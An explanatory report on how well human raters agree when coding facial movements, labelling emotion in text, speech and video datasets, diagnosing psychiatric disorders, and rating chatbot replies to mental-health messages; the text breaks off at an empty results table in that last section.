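The highest figure in the table comes from natural conversation, probably because coders find a few common movements easier to code than an actor's unusual grimace. The medical students did little with their faces besides smile, move their brows and open their mouths, and only eight action units appeared for an average of ten seconds or more per consultation.

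### Agreement that comes from discussion

Correia-Caeiro and colleagues measured agreement between coders while developing the marmoset system. Three coders already certified in other versions of FACS scored 24 short clips, with a mean agreement of 52%. They discussed the movements they had scored differently, refined the written descriptions and scored the same clips again, reaching 69%. After another discussion and a third round, mean agreement was 82%, although one pair of coders was still at 74%.

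Agreement rose on most movements, but by very different amounts. Agreement on the lowering of the area between the brows rose from 0.23 to 0.75 in the second round, then slipped to 0.71 in the third. Agreement on one form of upper-lip raising went from 0.38 to 0.40 and then to 0.75. The coders had agreed well on parted lips from the start (0.88). Agreement on prolonged eye closure began and ended at 0.43, which the team attributes to how rarely it occurred in the clips.

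Discussion of this kind improves measurement if it produces a rule that ties the code more closely to the movement. Under the marmoset manual, for instance, coders should score a brow raise only if they see the brow ridge itself move up, because a head tilt can also make the skin under the brow more visible. This rule corrects coders who had been scoring head tilts as brow raises. A written threshold can also remove a kind of rater offset, in which one coder needs a stronger movement than another before scoring it.

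But rising agreement on the same 24 clips doesn't show that the coding rules improved, because the three coders discussed the clips and may have simply learned one another's habits or remembered their earlier decisions. Two of the three could not see anyone else's scores during a round, which stopped them from copying but not from remembering. Testing the rules on new clips, and with new coders who had only the manual, would help show whether they had improved. The strongest check would be evidence from outside the group, such as direct tests of what the facial muscles do. For the human system, researchers ran such tests by stimulating the muscles electrically, but Correia-Caeiro and colleagues ruled out this invasive procedure for marmosets and relied on published dissections and comparisons with other species.

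The 24 clips are now the certification test for the marmoset system, with a pass mark of 70%. The answer key leaves out every occurrence on which the three coders did not agree perfectly. This is fair to candidates, who shouldn't fail over a movement the developers couldn't agree on. But a pass therefore shows agreement only on the clearer cases, and coders will meet the less clear ones in their own recordings without having been tested on them.

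Other teams enforce conformity more directly. In *Smiling in time*, a study of infants' smiles that used a simpler scheme than full FACS, six coders had to reach a kappa of 0.70 with a senior coder before they could work alone. The senior coder then checked about 15% of the infant data, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.89 at two ages. These figures measure how closely the team reproduced one person's judgments. The researchers also compared the manual codes with those of an automated system, which provided a comparison from outside the coders' training. In *Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Is Enhanced by the Goal of Inferring Emotional States*, two scorers independently re-coded the items on which they had disagreed, and the analysis used only the codes that matched. This made the data cleaner but removed the ambiguous faces from the results.

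### From movement to emotion

Le Mau and colleagues also used their actors' photographs to test how closely facial movements correspond to emotions. Online participants read the scenarios without seeing the faces and rated how strongly each scenario evoked each of 13 emotions. The team assigned each scenario to the emotion with the highest median rating. They then used the same index that measures agreement between coders to compare every pose with the facial movements that theorists have predicted for its scenario's emotion, such as a scowl for anger.

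The median match averaged 0.32 across all 13 emotions. It was below 0.40 for all except happiness (0.50), fear (0.44), surprise (0.44) and awe (0.63), and awe had only two poses. Coding errors account for some of the shortfall, since two coders looking at the same pose reached only 0.71, but errors can't easily account for all of it. The match was no better (0.30) when the team kept only the 444 most intense scenarios, so the scenarios were not too mild to produce the expected faces.

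The actors scowled in about 30% of the angry poses, and half of all the scowls came from scenarios that evoked something else. Software that labelled every scowl as anger would therefore miss about 70% of the angry poses, and half of its detections would be wrong, even if it detected scowls perfectly.

These were still photographs of North American actors, and the emotion labels came from readers of the scenarios, not from the actors. In studies that find a closer link between facial movement and emotion, participants tend to get more instruction. Scherer and colleagues gave 20 German actors an emotion word and a situation to imagine, and the actors used many of the predicted action units. FaceReader correctly classified 80% of the expressions that Skiendziel and colleagues tested, but the people making them had practised copying textbook examples of each emotion. A model trained on such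 faces would learn movements that reliably match emotion labels in the studio but that people often don't use elsewhere. Le Mau and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies in which the predicted configuration appeared in only about 22% of the emotional episodes it was supposed to express.

The lost-luggage recordings show how much the two tasks differ for annotators. Before the FACS coding, Hyniewska and colleagues asked office staff to mark where each passenger's mental state changed. The first two found this extremely difficult, and a third objected that the passengers were just talking and had no changes of state to mark. The team then gave the task to four people with relevant experience, including a FACS coder. They understood it at once but still sometimes disagreed about where a state began or ended. The researchers cut the contested moments where they could, so the kappa of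 0.66 for facial movement comes from clips already selected this way.

In an earlier study at the same baggage counter, which Scherer and colleagues describe, passengers also rated their own mood. Smiles that met the FACS criteria for genuine enjoyment were associated with high ratings of good humour from the airline's agents and from people who watched the videos, but were only weakly related to the passengers' own ratings.

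## Labelling emotion in text, speech and video

Most emotion-recognition software learns from datasets whose annotators name the emotion directly instead of coding facial movements. These annotators agree much less than FACS coders. Published kappas and alphas for emotion categories mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.5, whether the annotators are crowdworkers or a small trained panel.

### Text

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had 82 native English speakers from India label about 58,000 Reddit comments. Three raters read each comment without knowing its author or forum, and two more labelled it if no two of the three had chosen the same emotion. Raters could choose several emotions, but had to choose "neutral" if they were not reasonably confident of any.

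At least two raters shared a label on 94% of the comments, but this is a lenient test because three raters form three pairs that could match and five raters form ten. At least three raters shared a label on only 31%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from two randomly chosen ratings of each comment, ranges from 0.10 for grief to 0.75 for gratitude, and the 27 values average 0.29. Raters probably agree most on gratitude because people express it in a few set phrases such as "thank you". Rare emotions tend to have lower agreement, though fear, which is rare, has a higher kappa (0.39) than annoyance, which is common (0.19). After pilot rounds, Demszky and colleagues dropped several emotions, including boredom and calmness, because raters either seldom chose them or disagreed about them. Keeping these emotions might have lowered the average.

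An emotion that is hard to agree on in one dataset may be easier in another. The outside annotators Li and colleagues studied agreed most on grief, sadness and fear, although agreement on relief and realization was low in both projects.

Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages for *BRIGHTER*, with 2 to 30 annotators per text. They used crowdworkers for English, Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar, and recruited fluent speakers directly for the other languages. They reported a split-half score instead of an agreement coefficient. To calculate it, they randomly split the ratings in half, determined each emotion's level from each half, and counted how often the two levels matched. The average over 1,000 random splits was above 60%, which they considered reliable.

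This score tends to rise with the number of annotators, as the reliability of an average does, even if individuals agree no better. It also includes chance matches. For both reasons, it can't be compared with the kappas for GoEmotions. However, Muhammad and colleagues published the individual labels, so other researchers can calculate agreement and study why annotators differed.

### Speech

IEMOCAP, a widely used speech dataset, contains scripted and improvised dialogues by ten actors. According to the University of Southern California page on the dataset, at least three people annotated each utterance with emotion categories and for valence, arousal and dominance. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) reports that only six people did all the annotation.

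MSP-Podcast contains natural speech from podcasts. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that release 1.11 has 151,654 utterances. At least five crowdworkers judge each one. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024) reports a total of 14,363 annotators, who choose a primary emotion from nine options and secondary emotions from a list of 17. They also rate valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7.

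*Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 for emotion categories in MSP-Podcast. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha for arousal is 0.27 in MSP-Podcast and 0.68 in IEMOCAP, but alpha for valence is similar in both, at 0.33 and 0.30 respectively. Agreement on arousal may be higher in IEMOCAP because its actors signal arousal more clearly than podcast guests do, or because its panel of six annotators settled into a common use of the scale. It is impossible to tell which from these figures, because the recordings and the annotators both differ.

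Published kappas for IEMOCAP also conflict. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* gives 0.48, whereas Du, Labat and colleagues quote 0.27 with nine labels and 0.35 with six in *UniC*. The highest figure may cover only utterances for which most annotators chose the same emotion. Annotators could not settle on a label for 25% of IEMOCAP and 19% of MSP-Podcast, and excluding such utterances raises agreement. Researchers often exclude them when training models too. For example, *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) excludes podcast clips without a clear majority, so its results describe the less contested clips.

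### Faces and video clips

*AffectNet* (2017) reports that two annotators labelled the same 36,000 photographs of faces and chose the same category for 60.7% of them, a figure not corrected for chance. They agreed more on valence than on arousal, and their ratings were especially close when they had chosen the same category. The annotation software may have contributed to this closeness. *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021) explains that annotators had to click within a predefined region of the valence-arousal plane, which would have left them little room to differ if the region depended on the category. When a new group rated AffectNet images without this tool, their relative agreement was still very high for valence but only moderate for arousal, where some used the scale differently.

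For video, Du and colleagues had three students label YouTube clips of about ten seconds, mostly reviews. Kappa was 0.31 for seven emotions when the students saw and heard the full clip, and 0.47 when they read only the transcript. Tone of voice and facial expressions are more open to interpretation than words such as "awesome" and "boring". The clip boundaries also followed the subtitles, which may have suited labelling from text better. CMU-MOSEI, a larger YouTube dataset with three crowdworkers per clip, has an average alpha of 0.25, with 0.41 for happiness and 0.02 for fear.

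Du and colleagues suggest that natural expressions are harder to label than acted ones, and the highest kappa they quote, 0.59, comes from Chinese television series. But Palotti, Narula and colleagues, in *Analysis of Emotion Annotation Strength Improves Generalization in Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, found only a small difference when the same people labelled both. Three of the researchers listened to 317 clips, and their alpha was 0.30 for acted speech and 0.25 for natural speech. They agreed more on fear when it was acted (0.41 against 0.09), but more on happiness when it was natural (0.39 against 0.21). They reached 0.96 on the speaker's gender and 0.52 on age group, so their low agreement on emotion is probably not due to general carelessness.

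| Dataset | Annotators | Judgements per item | Label format | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions (text) | 82 native English speakers from India | 3 or 5 | One or more of 27 emotions, or neutral | Kappa 0.10 to 0.75 by emotion |
| BRIGHTER (text) | Crowdworkers and recruited fluent speakers | 2 to 30 | Six emotions, each rated 0 to 3 | Split-half match above 60% |
| IEMOCAP (acted speech) | Panel of six | At least 3 | Nine categories; three dimensions | Kappa 0.27; alpha 0.68 for arousal, 0.30 for valence |
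| MSP-Podcast (natural speech) | Crowdworkers | At least 5 | Nine primary categories; three dimensions | Kappa 0.23; alpha 0.27 for arousal, 0.33 for valence |
| Emozionalmente (acted speech) | 829 listeners | 5 | One of seven categories | Alpha 0.48 |
| AffectNet (photographs) | Two annotators | 2, for 36,000 images | One category; valence and arousal | 60.7% of categories match |
| CMU-MOSEI (video) | Crowdworkers | 3 | Six emotions, each rated 0 to 3 | Average alpha 0.25 |
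| UniC (video) | Three trained students | 3 for a shared subset, otherwise 1 | One of seven primary emotions | Kappa 0.31 |

### What the speaker intended and what listeners heard

Emozionalmente, an Italian speech dataset, labels each clip with both the emotion the speaker was trying to express and the emotions listeners heard. Its 431 speakers recorded 6,902 clips, each meant to convey one of six emotions or neutrality, and five listeners judged every one. Giordano and colleagues used it to test how much a model's score depends on whether the intended or the perceived emotion counts as correct.

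Individual listeners named the intended emotion 66% of the time, while the most common answer among the five listeners matched it for 79% of clips. That rate was 92% for neutral clips but only 67% for fear, which listeners often confused with sadness. They also tended to confuse joy with surprise and disgust with sadness. Poor recordings explain little of the disagreement, because removing ratings that listeners had flagged for audio quality raised alpha only from 0.48 to 0.50.

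When all five listeners agreed, they chose the intended emotion in all 1,792 clips. When four agreed, their answer was the intended emotion in 87% of clips, and when only two agreed and no other answer tied with theirs, the figure was 48%. The perfect result for groups of five is surprising, given how often groups of four were wrong. The dataset's creators may have removed clips that no listener had recognised, which would exclude any clip that all five got wrong.

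Giordano and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the outputs of three existing speech models. They tried 63 combinations of speech model, layer and classifier, with five training runs each, and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. The score was the share of clips classified correctly, averaged over the seven categories. The best score was 0.825 when the intended emotion counted as correct and 0.746 when the listeners' most common answer did. All 63 combinations scored lower on the listeners' answers.

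The choice of training labels doesn't seem to explain the drop. Across nine selected combinations, models matched the listeners' answers with an average score of 0.739 when trained on the intended emotion, 0.731 when trained on the listeners' own answers, and 0.736 when trained on the full spread of votes.

A likelier explanation is that five votes often don't produce a stable answer. Models trained on the most common answer matched it for 92% of test clips on which all listeners agreed, but for only 44% of clips on which the winning emotion had two votes and no other had more than one. When two emotions tied, a fixed rule chose the one listed first, so a model could be marked wrong for picking the other. Five other listeners might well have chosen a different emotion for many of these clips.

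The best model recovered the intended emotion slightly more often than the five listeners' most common answer did, although its score comes from the test clips and theirs from the whole dataset. It was trained on more than 4,000 examples labelled with the emotion the speaker had been told to express. Presenting 0.825 as the accuracy with which software recognises how people sound to others would overstate that accuracy by about eight percentage points. Both model scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best models by their results on the test clips.

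### Ratings made moment by moment

A continuous trace can show changes that a single label misses, such as a person becoming angry halfway through a video. In FeelTrace, a popular tool for recording traces, the annotator moves a cursor around a circle that represents valence and arousal, and the software records the cursor's position several times a second. Continuous rating is demanding and creates disagreements that a single label avoids.

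Annotators take time to notice a change and react to it. If a speaker becomes angry 10 seconds into a video, one annotator may move the cursor at 12 seconds and another at 15. Their traces differ for three seconds although they noticed the same change. Because reaction times vary, shifting every trace back by the same amount does not align them fully. Researchers can average the ratings over windows of several seconds, but this blurs brief expressions.

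An annotator's standards can also drift during a session. After ten minutes of calm conversation, a mild complaint may seem more intense than it would have at the start. A tired annotator may also stop returning the cursor to neutral. Subtracting the annotator's average rating removes a constant offset but not this drift.

Finally, some annotators use much more of the scale than others. Suppose two traces both average zero, but one annotator always moves the cursor four times as far as the other. The traces have an ordinary correlation of 1 but a concordance correlation of 0.47. Stretching every trace to the same range would remove the difference, but would also make someone who saw only faint emotion look like someone who saw strong emotion.

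The usual coefficients can hide these problems. Many studies of continuous ratings report Cronbach's alpha, which treats annotators like questions in a test and estimates how consistent their combined score is. In *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023), ten crowdworkers tracked the brightness of a green screen. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16.

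### Ranking instead of rating

If annotators agree that a person is becoming more agitated but disagree about how agitated the person is, it may be better to ask only about the change. *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation* (Yannakakis and Martínez, 2015) tested this idea. Four researchers trained in emotion annotation labelled five short videos twice, once with a version of FeelTrace and once with a new tool called AffectRank, in random order. AffectRank has eight buttons for the possible directions of change in valence and arousal, and annotators click only when they notice a change. They made 12 to 64 clicks per video, while FeelTrace recorded about 1,000 to 1,700 positions.

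To compare the tools, Yannakakis and Martínez divided the videos into three- or five-second windows. For FeelTrace, they averaged the positions in each window. For AffectRank, they added up the clicks and recorded whether the total rose or fell from one window to the next. Krippendorff's alpha was higher on average with AffectRank for both window lengths, reaching 0.41 for valence.

Part of the gain came from having fewer options. When the researchers treated the eight buttons as unordered categories, alpha was between 0.15 and 0.29, still higher than FeelTrace's. Converting the FeelTrace ratings into rises and falls brought agreement on arousal close to AffectRank's, but agreement on valence remained much lower. For arousal, reanalysing ordinary ratings may therefore achieve most of what a ranking tool does.

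Yannakakis and Martínez conclude that rating is holding the field back, which is a strong claim to base on four annotators and five videos, three of them chosen because the people in them were especially expressive. The comparison is also imperfect, since alpha measures disagreement differently for ratings and for rises and falls. Even an alpha of 0.41 is well below the usual thresholds.

Barthet and colleagues later used RankTrace, in which annotators turn a mouse wheel up or down with no fixed limits. Ten trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 for screen brightness and 0.73 for the pitch of a tone. This suggests people can track relative changes in a simple signal fairly consistently, but the study did not compare RankTrace with a rating tool.

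Ranking also loses information about the level of emotion. Annotators can record the same sequence of clicks for a calm person who becomes irritated and an irritated person who becomes furious. Ranking doesn't resolve disagreements about the change either, such as when one annotator hears a sarcastic remark as hostile and another hears it as playful. The comparisons used to train reward models have both limits.

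### Whether expertise or training raises agreement

Du and colleagues used an annotation test to select three students from 14 candidates, then measured their agreement before and after a training session of about four hours. The students first labelled 94 clips independently, choosing from 26 labels. During the training they discussed 64 of the clips and labelled them jointly, and afterwards they relabelled the other 30 independently.

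| What the students saw or heard | Kappa before training | Kappa after training |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Audio | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Silent video | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Full clip | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Agreement improved most on full clips, which the students had also practised on most, but agreement on valence in the audio fell from an interval alpha of 0.70 to 0.57. No comparison group relabelled the clips without training, so familiarity with the clips may explain some of the improvement.

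The training may have taught the students some finer distinctions. When Du and colleagues merged the 26 labels into five groups, kappa for full clips was 0.28 before training and 0.42 after it. With seven groups, which separated confusion from neutral and surprise from contentment, kappa was 0.22 before training and 0.45 after it. Across all the clips that all three students labelled, kappa with seven groups was only 0.31, so some of the improvement may not have carried over to new clips, although this larger set may include ratings from before the training.

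Barthet and colleagues had ten trained annotators (research staff and master's students) and 25 crowdworkers track how engaged people seemed while playing video games, then compared the trained annotators with the ten most reliable crowdworkers. The trained annotators' traces moved in the same direction as their group's typical trace about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the crowdworkers.

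Attention and working conditions, rather than expertise, could account for much of the gap between the trained group and the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers also did much worse at tracking brightness and pitch, which requires no knowledge of emotion. On pitch, their Krippendorff's alpha was −0.13. The trained group worked in one room on the same equipment, with researchers present to answer questions, while the crowdworkers used their own equipment wherever they liked.

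Barthet and colleagues recommend screening annotators with the brightness and pitch tests because the results correctly predicted whether an annotator would label engagement reliably in 16 of 20 cases. In this sample, accepting every trained annotator and rejecting every crowdworker would have been correct in 19.

The study by Palotti and colleagues allows a rougher comparison between researchers and crowdworkers, because 212 of its clips came from CMU-MOSEI, which crowdworkers had already labelled. The three researchers agreed with each other more than the crowdworkers did on sadness (alpha 0.26 against 0.12) and anger (0.26 against 0.18), but less on happiness (0.36 against 0.41). The researchers were at a disadvantage because they had only the audio, and the crowdworkers' figures cover all of CMU-MOSEI. The two groups' average ratings of the same clips had a mean correlation of only 0.34,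 and the correlation for fear was 0.05.

Similar annotators do not always agree either. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes the three people who labelled *The Old Man and the Sea* as expert annotators who were similar on the surface but still diverged substantially. They had read the whole novel before labelling any of it, so a lack of context is unlikely to explain their differences.

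## Clinicians diagnosing the same patient

Unlike annotators of texts and recordings, clinicians can question the person whose state they are judging, which gives them far more information than a ten-second clip. But interviews add a source of disagreement, because two clinicians may ask different questions, and a patient may answer the same question differently on another day. Agreement on a diagnosis therefore depends heavily on how researchers arrange the interviews. For major depression, kappa was 0.28 in one large trial and 0.84 in a small study with a very different design.

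### The DSM-5 field trials

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) contains the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for each disorder. Before publishing the fifth edition in 2013, the association tested draft criteria at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians who had never met the patient and could not see each other's conclusions. The two interviews took place between four hours and two weeks apart, so few patients would have developed or recovered from a disorder in between. The clinicians, who had received about four hours of training, interviewed in their usual way and then completed a computerized checklist of symptoms. The trials included 279 clinicians and 2,246 patients,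 and more than 86% of the patients had both interviews.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier et al., 2013) reports reasonably precise kappas for 15 adult and 8 child diagnoses. Twenty of the 23 kappas ranged from 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder to 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia. The other three were close to zero, including two for a proposed diagnosis of mixed anxiety and depression, which was tested separately in adults and children.

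Kappa was only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, but 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Differences between clinics don't explain the gap, because two Texas sites that tested both diagnoses had kappas of 0.27 and 0.25 for depression but 0.63 and 0.69 for PTSD.

The trials used a version called the intraclass kappa, which is the chance that a second clinician diagnoses a disorder when the first did, minus the chance when the first did not. At the Houston site, about 36% of patients had major depression under the new criteria, and kappa was 0.25. The second clinician therefore had about a 52% chance of diagnosing depression if the first had, and a 27% chance if the first had not. For PTSD, the corresponding chances were 82% and 13%.

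Regier and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to patients who have several disorders at once. Suppose one clinician finds that a patient meets the full criteria for PTSD, depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They agree only about PTSD. Kappa is the same whether the first clinician asked more questions or the two heard the same answers and drew the line between disorders differently.

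Agreement also varied between sites that used the same criteria and training. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. The kappa for a diagnosis therefore depends partly on which patients and clinicians took part.

### How much agreement to expect

Before the results came in, the trials' designers argued that a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They pointed out that doctors in other fields often do no better when they examine the same patient separately; for skin infections in children, kappa was between 0.39 and 0.43. They also thought earlier psychiatric trials had made agreement look better than it was in ordinary practice. William Narrow, the association's associate director of research, told Psychiatric News that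 the new design reduced or removed features that would artificially raise reliability.

Robert Spitzer, who had led the work on the third edition (DSM-III), objected to the lower standard. In a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2012), he and two colleagues noted that the researchers who studied the skin infections had called their own kappas "poor", and argued that psychiatry should not adopt a poor result from elsewhere in medicine as its standard. In the DSM-III trials, only kappas above 0.7 had counted as good agreement. Clarke and colleagues called 0.40 to 0.59 "good", though they called 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" rather than acceptable.

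The DSM-III trials reported an overall kappa of 0.72, but this is hard to compare directly with the DSM-5 results. Two-thirds of the DSM-III patients also had two separate interviews, so the number of interviews can't explain the whole difference. However, the DSM-III researchers often calculated kappa for broad groups of disorders, so one clinician's diagnosis of depression and another's of mania counted as agreement on "affective disorder". Under the DSM-III rules, clinicians also had to leave out some milder diagnoses when a patient had a more severe one, which removed many of the disagreements that Regier and colleagues describe.

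The designers were right that separate interviews in ordinary clinics should produce lower figures. But the comparison with other fields shows only that psychiatry is not unusual. A second opinion that confirms depression about half the time is still weak support for a treatment decision.

### Structured interviews

In a structured interview, the clinician works through a written schedule of questions, often with rules for scoring the answers. The K-SADS is a widely used schedule for children and adolescents. In *Navigating young minds*, Kolaitis, Zaravinos-Tsakos and colleagues (2023) tested a Greek version at a children's hospital in Athens. For 27 randomly chosen patients, one psychiatrist conducted the interview while a second rater coded it independently. Agreement between raters on major depression, measured by kappa, was 0.84.

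That figure is probably too high. Kolaitis and colleagues also report that the two raters agreed on 85% of patients. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, that level of agreement can't produce a kappa much above 0.70, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. Even 0.70 would be far above the field trials' 0.28, but the K-SADS raters were judging the same patient's answers to the same questions on the same day.

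In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) had trained interviewers, some of them students, interview 60 people twice with fixed questions, on average nine days apart. A computer program then applied the diagnostic criteria to the recorded answers. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.90 for PTSD, although only six people met the criteria for PTSD in either interview. For social anxiety disorder it was 0.29, according to a published correction.

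The social anxiety result shows how changes in a patient's answers can affect a diagnosis. Twelve people met the criteria in one interview but not the other, and for nine of them the two interviews differed on only one criterion. Their answers changed most often on how long the anxiety had lasted and whether they avoided the situations they feared. Since the program applied the same rules each time, differences in clinical judgment can't explain these reversals. Some people may have remembered their symptoms differently, and others may have answered more briefly the second time to shorten an interview that took two hours on average.

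In a larger body of evidence, the reliability of repeated structured interviews falls between the two extremes. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2026) combined 46 studies with 8,146 participants. The pooled kappa was 0.69, according to HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026). A summary by the software company NovoPsych, *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, gives a kappa of about 0.64 for depressive disorders.

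| Study | What the second rater worked from | Kappa for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Regier and colleagues | A separate interview in the clinician's usual style | 0.28 |
| Xie and colleagues | A separate structured interview | About 0.64 |
| Hoyer and colleagues | A separate interview with fixed questions, scored by a program | 0.77 |
| Kolaitis and colleagues | The same structured interview | 0.84, probably overstated |

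The studies in the table recruited different people, so the steps between them don't measure the effect of structure alone. The field trials took consecutive clinic patients, including those with unclear or overlapping symptoms. Hoyer and colleagues recruited partly through advertisements, and 17 of their 60 participants had no disorder in either interview. Clinicians agree more easily about a group that includes many healthy people.

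*Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* isolates the effect of a second interview better, because it used the same questions for both comparisons. Kappa for low sexual interest or arousal was 0.89 when a second rater listened to a recording of the first interview, and 0.69 when there was a second interview. Disagreements rose from 5 among 99 women to 15 among 100.

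Structured interviews do not guarantee high agreement either. According to NovoPsych, Xie and colleagues found that the choice of interview schedule, the time between interviews and the clinical setting did not explain why results for mental disorders varied so much between studies. Agreement was higher for substance use disorders than for mental disorders. Laura Duncan, the senior author, suggests in a statement quoted by epocrates that structured interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those whose diagnosis relies on personal experience and interpretation. By that reasoning, much of emotional life would also be harder to assess with structured interviews.

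The ranking of diagnoses varies across studies. PTSD had one of the highest kappas in the field trials, at 0.67, but *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025), a meta-analysis of 93 studies, found that it had the lowest, at a similar 0.60. The larger change was in anxiety disorders, which had a pooled kappa of 0.65 in the meta-analysis, whereas generalized anxiety disorder had only 0.20 in the trials.

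### Severity scores and self-harm

A small change in a patient's answers can reverse a yes-or-no diagnosis near the threshold, but it moves a severity score by only a point or two, so scores tend to look more reliable. *The assessment of reliability generalisation of clinician-administered PTSD scale for DSM-5 (CAPS-5)* (2024) pooled five studies in which clinicians rated the severity of PTSD on two occasions. Reliability was 0.85 for the total score and lowest, at 0.76, for avoidance symptoms. Di Forti and colleagues found a similar contrast for personality disorders, with a pooled kappa of 0.65 and an intraclass correlation of 0.85 in studies that used it instead of kappa.

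Clarke and colleagues allowed for this by requiring an intraclass correlation of at least 0.60 for agreement on a score to count as "good", compared with a kappa of 0.40 for a diagnosis. Clinicians can also disagree about decisions even when the correlation between their scores is high. If a clinic offers treatment above a fixed cut-off, two clinicians whose scores differ by one point may make opposite recommendations.

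The field trials also included a proposed diagnosis of nonsuicidal self-injury, meant to distinguish patients who cut themselves without suicidal intent from those at serious risk of suicide. At one site, kappa was −0.03. The diagnosis was so rare there that the formula gives this value when no patient receives it from both clinicians. At another site, kappa was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.99. Only seven patients from the target group completed both interviews at each site, so neither result reliably measures how well clinicians can make the distinction.

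### The same information, different diagnoses

Structured interviews raise agreement partly because they lead clinicians to collect the same information, so higher agreement does not show that clinicians would weigh that information alike. In the DIA-X-5 study, the program made the diagnoses instead of the interviewers, so the kappas measure how consistently people answered and interviewers recorded the answers. Two psychiatrists who read those answers might still have disagreed with the program or with each other.

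A better test is to give clinicians the same information and let each decide independently. *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Maj, Fiorillo and Luciano, 2018) reports a trial of the World Health Organization's diagnostic guidelines in 13 countries, in which pairs of clinicians relied on the same clinical information for each patient. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. *ICD-11 Guidelines for mental and behavioral disorders of children and adolescents* describes a smaller study in Mexico City, where two psychiatrists attended each interview with a child or adolescent. Kappa was 0.81 for disruptive behaviour disorders but only 0.46 to 0.53 for mood disorders, anxiety disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

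In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose written cases instead of interviewing patients. Doctors given the same case therefore judged the same text, as psychiatrists do when they rate the same chatbot reply. Each doctor received up to two of nine cases and chose from 30 diagnoses. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Psychiatrists agreed slightly more than residents (0.50 against 0.45), but this difference could easily be due to chance, and years of experience made no significant difference.

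Agreement depended strongly on the case. For the depression case, 88% of doctors chose the researchers' reference diagnosis, so two doctors picked at random would both have chosen it about 77% of the time. This suggests that the low kappa for depression in the DSM-5 trials came more from overlapping disorders and differences between interviews than from doctors failing to recognise a clear case. For the three schizophrenia cases, only 37% to 54% chose the reference diagnosis. The others often chose obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder.

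Disagreements among psychiatrists have followed patterns. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) describes a 1970 study that compared hospital diagnoses in New York and London. It found that London psychiatrists would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many of the patients whom New York doctors had diagnosed with schizophrenia. In a collection of views on DSM-5, Nemeroff, Weinberger and colleagues (2013) recall a common observation that, before DSM-III, a patient's diagnosis depended mainly on where the psychiatrist had trained. Psychoanalytic and biological programmes taught different ways of interpreting the same symptoms. Explicit criteria reduced these differences in standards by giving clinicians a shared list of symptoms and a shared rule for weighing them.

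Boberg and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects systematic differences in clinical interpretation rather than random error. The pattern of diagnoses supports their view that the disagreement isn't random, since careless choices would have been more scattered. But it doesn't establish that the doctors held different standards, because the pattern would be similar if many of them had misunderstood the criteria in the same way. The reference diagnoses don't show which explanation is right either, because for seven of the nine cases they came from a consensus among the researchers and senior colleagues, who may have their own standard.

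## Experts rating empathy and safety in supportive replies

Two psychiatrists who read the same chatbot reply have the same information, as did the doctors who diagnosed written cases. But they must also decide what a good reply would have been, which diagnostic manuals don't cover. Published agreement on such judgments ranges from almost none to very high. Much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the task, especially how much they decide in advance in the rubric, the written guide to what each score means.

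### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages from imaginary users who showed signs of problems such as suicidal thinking, psychosis, addiction or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The messages varied in severity and directness. In one message about drinking, the user only hints at an "elaborate" after-work routine, while in a more direct version the user complains of hangovers. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, for a total of 360 replies.

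Three certified psychiatrists then rated every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. They had first attended a 90-minute calibration session. The table shows how closely their ratings matched and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Krippendorff's alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
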